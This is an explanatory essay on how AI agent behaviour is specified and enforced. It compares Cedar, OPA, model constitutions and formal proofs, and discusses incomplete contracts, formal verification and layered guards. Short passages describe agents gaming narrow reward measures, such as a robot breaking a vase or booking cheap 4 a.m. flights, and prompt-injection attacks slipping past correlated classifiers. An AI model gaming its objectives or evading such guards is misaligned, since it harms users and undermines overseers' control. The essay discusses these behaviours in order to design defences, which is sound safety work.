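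An expiry date forces someone to notice a missing owner, but the company has to decide what happens on that date. If the whole specification lapses and the software allows anything that no rule forbids, the agent loses all its limits. It is safer to let the permissions expire and keep the prohibitions. The dosing agent would then stop making suggestions, and doctors would have to look up doses themselves until the hospital appointed a new owner.

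## Do existing systems have these properties, and can one system have them all?

Kumar and Jha argue that no existing system has all six properties and that the field of AI specification is too immature to have produced one. They note that software engineering, database design and cryptography each have a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining the work of different teams, and established ways to govern changes. Their comparison lists "None" for AI specification in all four categories.

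### Kumar and Jha's diagnosis

They accept that they would be wrong if closer inspection showed that existing work already meets these four indicators. That is a fair condition, but the paper gives readers no way to apply it. A footnote lists the kinds of system they considered, including agent frameworks, Cedar, Open Policy Agent (OPA) and published model specs, but gives no written rules for what counts as meeting an indicator.

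The verdicts depend heavily on such rules. Kumar and Jha object that nobody can combine a constitution with a Cedar policy, even if both express the same constraint. AI specification fails if a standard has to work across languages. But they credit software engineering with module systems, even though a programmer can't simply import a Python module into a Java program either. If a standard only has to work within one language, Cedar passes. Kumar and Jha themselves call Cedar's semantics, composability and versioning "precisely what Layer 2 should look like" for access control (Layer 2 is their name for specification).

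The claim that none of the listed systems has governance is also too strong. The list includes model specs, and OpenAI had published its model spec in dated versions for two years. Dated versions are a recognised part of governance, though not all of it.

The claim about vocabulary is better supported, since researchers use even a basic term such as "sound" in opposite senses. Requirements engineers have had IEEE 830's list of design principles for decades, but AI developers haven't agreed on which items apply to their work.

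The diagnosis is therefore right that constitutions, access policies and proofs have no common discipline, but wrong if it means that none of them has any of the four properties. To test it properly, two people could separately apply a written rubric to 50 deployed agents and report how often they agree. This would also test Kumar and Jha's claim, for which they give no figures, that almost no current deployment's specifications would pass a regulatory audit.

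### Four kinds of system compared

The table includes the AWS services that run Cedar for agents. TLA+ and Lean stand for formal specification languages and theorem provers generally.

| Property | Cedar | OPA | Constitutions and model specs | TLA+ and Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitability | Partly: AWS translates English into rules, but wrong translations can pass its checks | Weak: authors write code in Rego, OPA's language | Yes: anyone can write principles in English | No: authors need long training |
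| Composability | Yes for single requests: one fixed rule, and a solver finds conflicts | Partly: teams must first agree on conventions | No: two texts have no defined joint meaning | Partly: conjunction is exact, but a search for conflicts may not finish |
| Conformity | Partly: a schema catches wrong names and types, but not wrong meanings | Weak: teams choose their own terms and data formats | No: careful judges interpret one principle differently | Partly: teams can import one exact definition, if they agree on it |
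| Adversary-awareness | Partly: the checker is outside the agent, but policies don't list assumed attacks | Partly, for the same reasons | Weak: a manipulated model may ignore the text | Yes: authors can model an attacker's possible moves |
| Traceability | Mostly: the engine lists the policies behind a decision, except when it refuses for lack of a permission | Partly: logs can include the policy version, but authors must add the clause | No: nobody can reliably link a refusal to a sentence | Only with a separate monitor that logs decisions |
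| Governability | Partly: teams can version policies but must supply owners and approvals | Partly, for the same reasons | Partly: owners can publish versions, but a change in wording has no exact effect | Partly: teams can version files but may have to redo proofs |

These verdicts differ from Kumar and Jha's mainly on constitutions and Cedar. Kumar and Jha deny that constitutions are governable once a model is deployed, while the table gives partial credit because the text is versioned. They also criticise Cedar for not naturally expressing concerns specific to AI. That criticism was already partly out of date when they published it in July 2026, because in June AWS had begun to let Cedar policies use classifier scores for prompt injection and harmful content. Cutler and colleagues, who developed Cedar, found its policies at least as readable as Rego's, but they call this judgement subjective.

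No column has all six properties. The hospital could combine systems, using a constitution to guide training, Cedar to check tool calls, and a TLA+ proof to verify the checker's logic. It would then have to keep three texts consistent. If the safety committee lowered a dose limit in Cedar but not in the constitution, the model might keep proposing doses that the checker blocks.

### Where the properties conflict

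Some of the gaps in the table are hard to close because improving one property makes another worse. Plain language, for example, makes rules easier to write but gives them less definite meanings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote a principle from Anthropic's earlier constitution that asks for the response that makes "the fewest assumptions about the user" beyond what the dialogue supports. The principle is easy to write, but two careful reviewers could disagree about which response complies. If a traveller asks for "a room for me and Alex", booking a double bed assumes they are a couple, booking two single beds assumes they aren't, and some people would find it intrusive to be asked. The rule "if the request doesn't specify the beds, ask" has a single meaning, but it covers only beds, so smoking, stairs and breakfast would need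 further rules.

Expressive rules are harder to check for conflicts. Suppose one rule requires the agent to pay a traveller's $40 parking fee every day and another caps spending on the trip at $1,000. The agent can obey both for 25 days but must break one on the 26th. A solver that examines only the first 20 days misses the conflict, and no fixed number of days is enough for every set of rules. If rules can raise and lower two totals of unlimited size and test whether each is zero, they can simulate any computer program, so no program can determine in every case whether such rules conflict. Cedar avoids this problem by leaving out history and loops. A language with history could instead cap the totals and the number of steps, which makes a complete search possible but sometimes very slow.

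Proofs can take a lot of work to maintain when a specification changes often. Suppose a team has proved that its payment checker never lets a session spend more than $1,000, and finance raises the limit to $1,500. The old proof doesn't cover the new limit. If the team had proved the result for any limit L, it could change the number without repeating the proof. But changing "per session" to "per day" would still require a new proof, because the checker would have to add up charges from sessions that may run at the same time.

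Frequent replacement also limits the evidence that a system can gain from operation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is about even. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n hours. With such reasons, 10,000 failure-free hours of running a checker (about 14 months) would support confidence in the next 100,000. If the team replaces the checker every week and treats each version as new, a single copy accumulates only 168 hours, enough to support 1,680.

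The last conflict is between rules learned in training and clauses that an investigator can look up. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test in which ChatGPT had to imagine it was an assistance robot. A woman leaves a supermarket with several bags and reaches for a small child's hand as they approach the car park. The model explained why it should offer to carry some bags instead of taking the child's hand. It did this without a written rule about bags and car parks, but if a real robot chose wrongly, an investigator would have no clause to trace the choice to. A company could add the clause "never take a child's hand", which would be traceable but would also stop the robot from pulling a child out of the path of a car.

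These conflicts matter much less for simple clauses. A finance officer can type a spending limit into a form, and two limits combine into the lower one. Teams can share a definition of a committed charge and enforce the limit at the payment tool, regardless of what the agent has read. The log can include the relevant clause, and a named director can approve changes. One system could therefore have all six properties for this kind of rule. It couldn't have them all for "be considerate to the customer" unless somebody replaced that principle with narrower rules, which would lose some of its meaning.

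### Incomplete contracts

Even a system with all six properties would enforce only the clauses people thought to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to the problem of writing a complete contingent contract, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. Such a contract would specify an agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one in practice, because people can't imagine every situation, writing terms for the ones they can imagine is expensive, and a court can't verify some of the relevant facts. Parties also sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later.

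Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. A buyer might agree to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that turn out to be rotten. Neither party would expect the buyer to pay for rotten peas, and courts and customs supply missing terms like this one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a robot that gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that other people would blame her for breaking it. Adding "don't break anything" wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must learn to predict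 what a community would condemn in each context.

This is a strong objection to any attempt to specify good behaviour completely. It is weaker against a spending limit, which people can set without anticipating every way an agent might waste money. But the limit can still be wrong in an unforeseen case. If a hurricane closes the airport and the only flight home costs $1,100, a $1,000 limit will strand the traveller, even though her employer would pay. A manager who can approve exceptions at night would solve most such cases.

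In one standard result from economics, the parties to a contract do best if the authority to decide when no clause applies goes to whoever makes the more important of the decisions that the contract can't cover. For an agent, the default rule allocates this authority. If the software blocks any action that isn't permitted, people decide about new kinds of action, and if it allows any action that isn't prohibited, the agent decides. A bank should probably use the first default for wire transfers, but it could use the second for sorting search results.

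Rewarding only what a program can measure can lead an AI system to neglect the rest of its job. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair, for example, gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to weaken the incentive for a measurable task so that a worker doesn't neglect the others. If developers train an AI travel agent only to stay within budget and get confirmations on time, it may learn to book cheap flights at 4 a.m. This is another reason to use such clauses as limits instead of training targets.

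Outside norms can fill some of these gaps, but a model that has learned them is hard to audit and may misjudge the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a text, which may come from a non-native speaker who wants clearer English or a student hiding plagiarism, and a program that guards the model can't distinguish the two. They conclude that guards applying general ethical rules can provide only weak assurance. Norms are therefore better used to guide an agent within firm limits than to replace those limits.

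### Proofs about the physical world

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI also object that a proof about a model may reveal little about the world. Some advocates have proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with a proof that they will not make anything dangerous. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The function of much human RNA is still unknown. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a virus can take weeks to cause harm.

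Engineers already use formal verification on machines that act in the physical world, but to check narrower claims. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it to look for design errors in the navigation computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. That work could rule out certain faults in the computer's design, but not physical failures such as a torn parachute or a failed transistor.

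Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can account for its own uncertainty, and they accept a bound on the probability of failure rather than certainty. As evidence that theory improves safety, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This shows that imperfect models can save many lives. It is weaker evidence for guarantees against AI, because an AI system might search for cases its designers overlooked, which a bridge can't do.

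*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) also finds that progress varies by field. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science with proofs that anyone can check in minutes, but methods for checking AI in engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind. Taylor heads a company that develops AI with trusted outputs, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, one would expect this contrast, since a proof can be checked without measurements of the world.

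A rule about digital actions has much the same advantage. A checker can work out that $850 plus $200 exceeds $1,000 without modeling biology. Two parts of the objection still apply. First, a customer who receives a proof about a company's checker can't easily tell whether the company's server is running that checker. Second, other people's software is also part of the world. A programmer can prove that an agent's code never writes outside its own memory, but can't prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. That proof would require an accurate model of the database, including its bugs.

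### Layers of guards

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on AI components as little as possible. Their approach requires engineers to understand the critical parts of a system almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so engineers put simpler programs, called guards, around it.

Guards differ in whether they need AI to perceive the world. An AI-controlled drone may be safe as long as it stays within a fixed region of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position and override the controls at the boundary, so engineers can verify the guard in the usual way. A self-driving car has to avoid pedestrians, and a guard that recognises pedestrians usually needs machine learning itself. A guard can enforce the travel agent's spending limit without AI, but the financial firm's ban on recommendations drawn from news items requires a classifier to recognise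 a recommendation.

Designers can sometimes turn the harder problem into the easier one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, so that it doesn't need to recognise other traffic. A travel company could likewise give its agent a prepaid card holding $1,000 and no access to other accounts. If the card can't be overdrawn, the limit holds even when the agent pays through a browser instead of the payment tool.

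When no simple guard is enough, they recommend several layers. A nuclear plant has one system for normal operation, a second that keeps it within safe limits, and a third that can shut it down. The financial firm could train its assistant to ignore instructions in news items, use a classifier to check drafts, and hold every payment to a new account until someone has phoned the client. Holding payments is slow and annoying, but the first two layers would make alarms less frequent.

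It is hard to calculate how much safety the layers add. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of AI components as if they were independent, because some situations are difficult for every system. If two classifiers each miss one attack in 100, and half of the attacks that fool the first also fool the second, one attack in 200 gets past both, instead of one in 10,000. The phone call is more likely to catch different attacks because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the email.

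Defenders of partial specifications can reasonably answer the general objections by pointing to such guards. The prepaid card prevents a class of overspending without anyone having to define a good trip or model the traveller's body. Even the critique published by FAR.AI broadly supports formally verified software tools, though it argues that they cannot replace other work on AI safety.

That defence doesn't apply to building good behaviour out of thousands of narrow rules. In the 1980s, many companies tried to capture expert knowledge in expert systems, programs that reasoned from large collections of rules. Bloomfield and Rushby report that these systems declined partly because rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together. A travel company that tried to define a good trip with 5,000 clauses would probably have the same trouble, and a prepaid card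 would still be its best protection against overspending.
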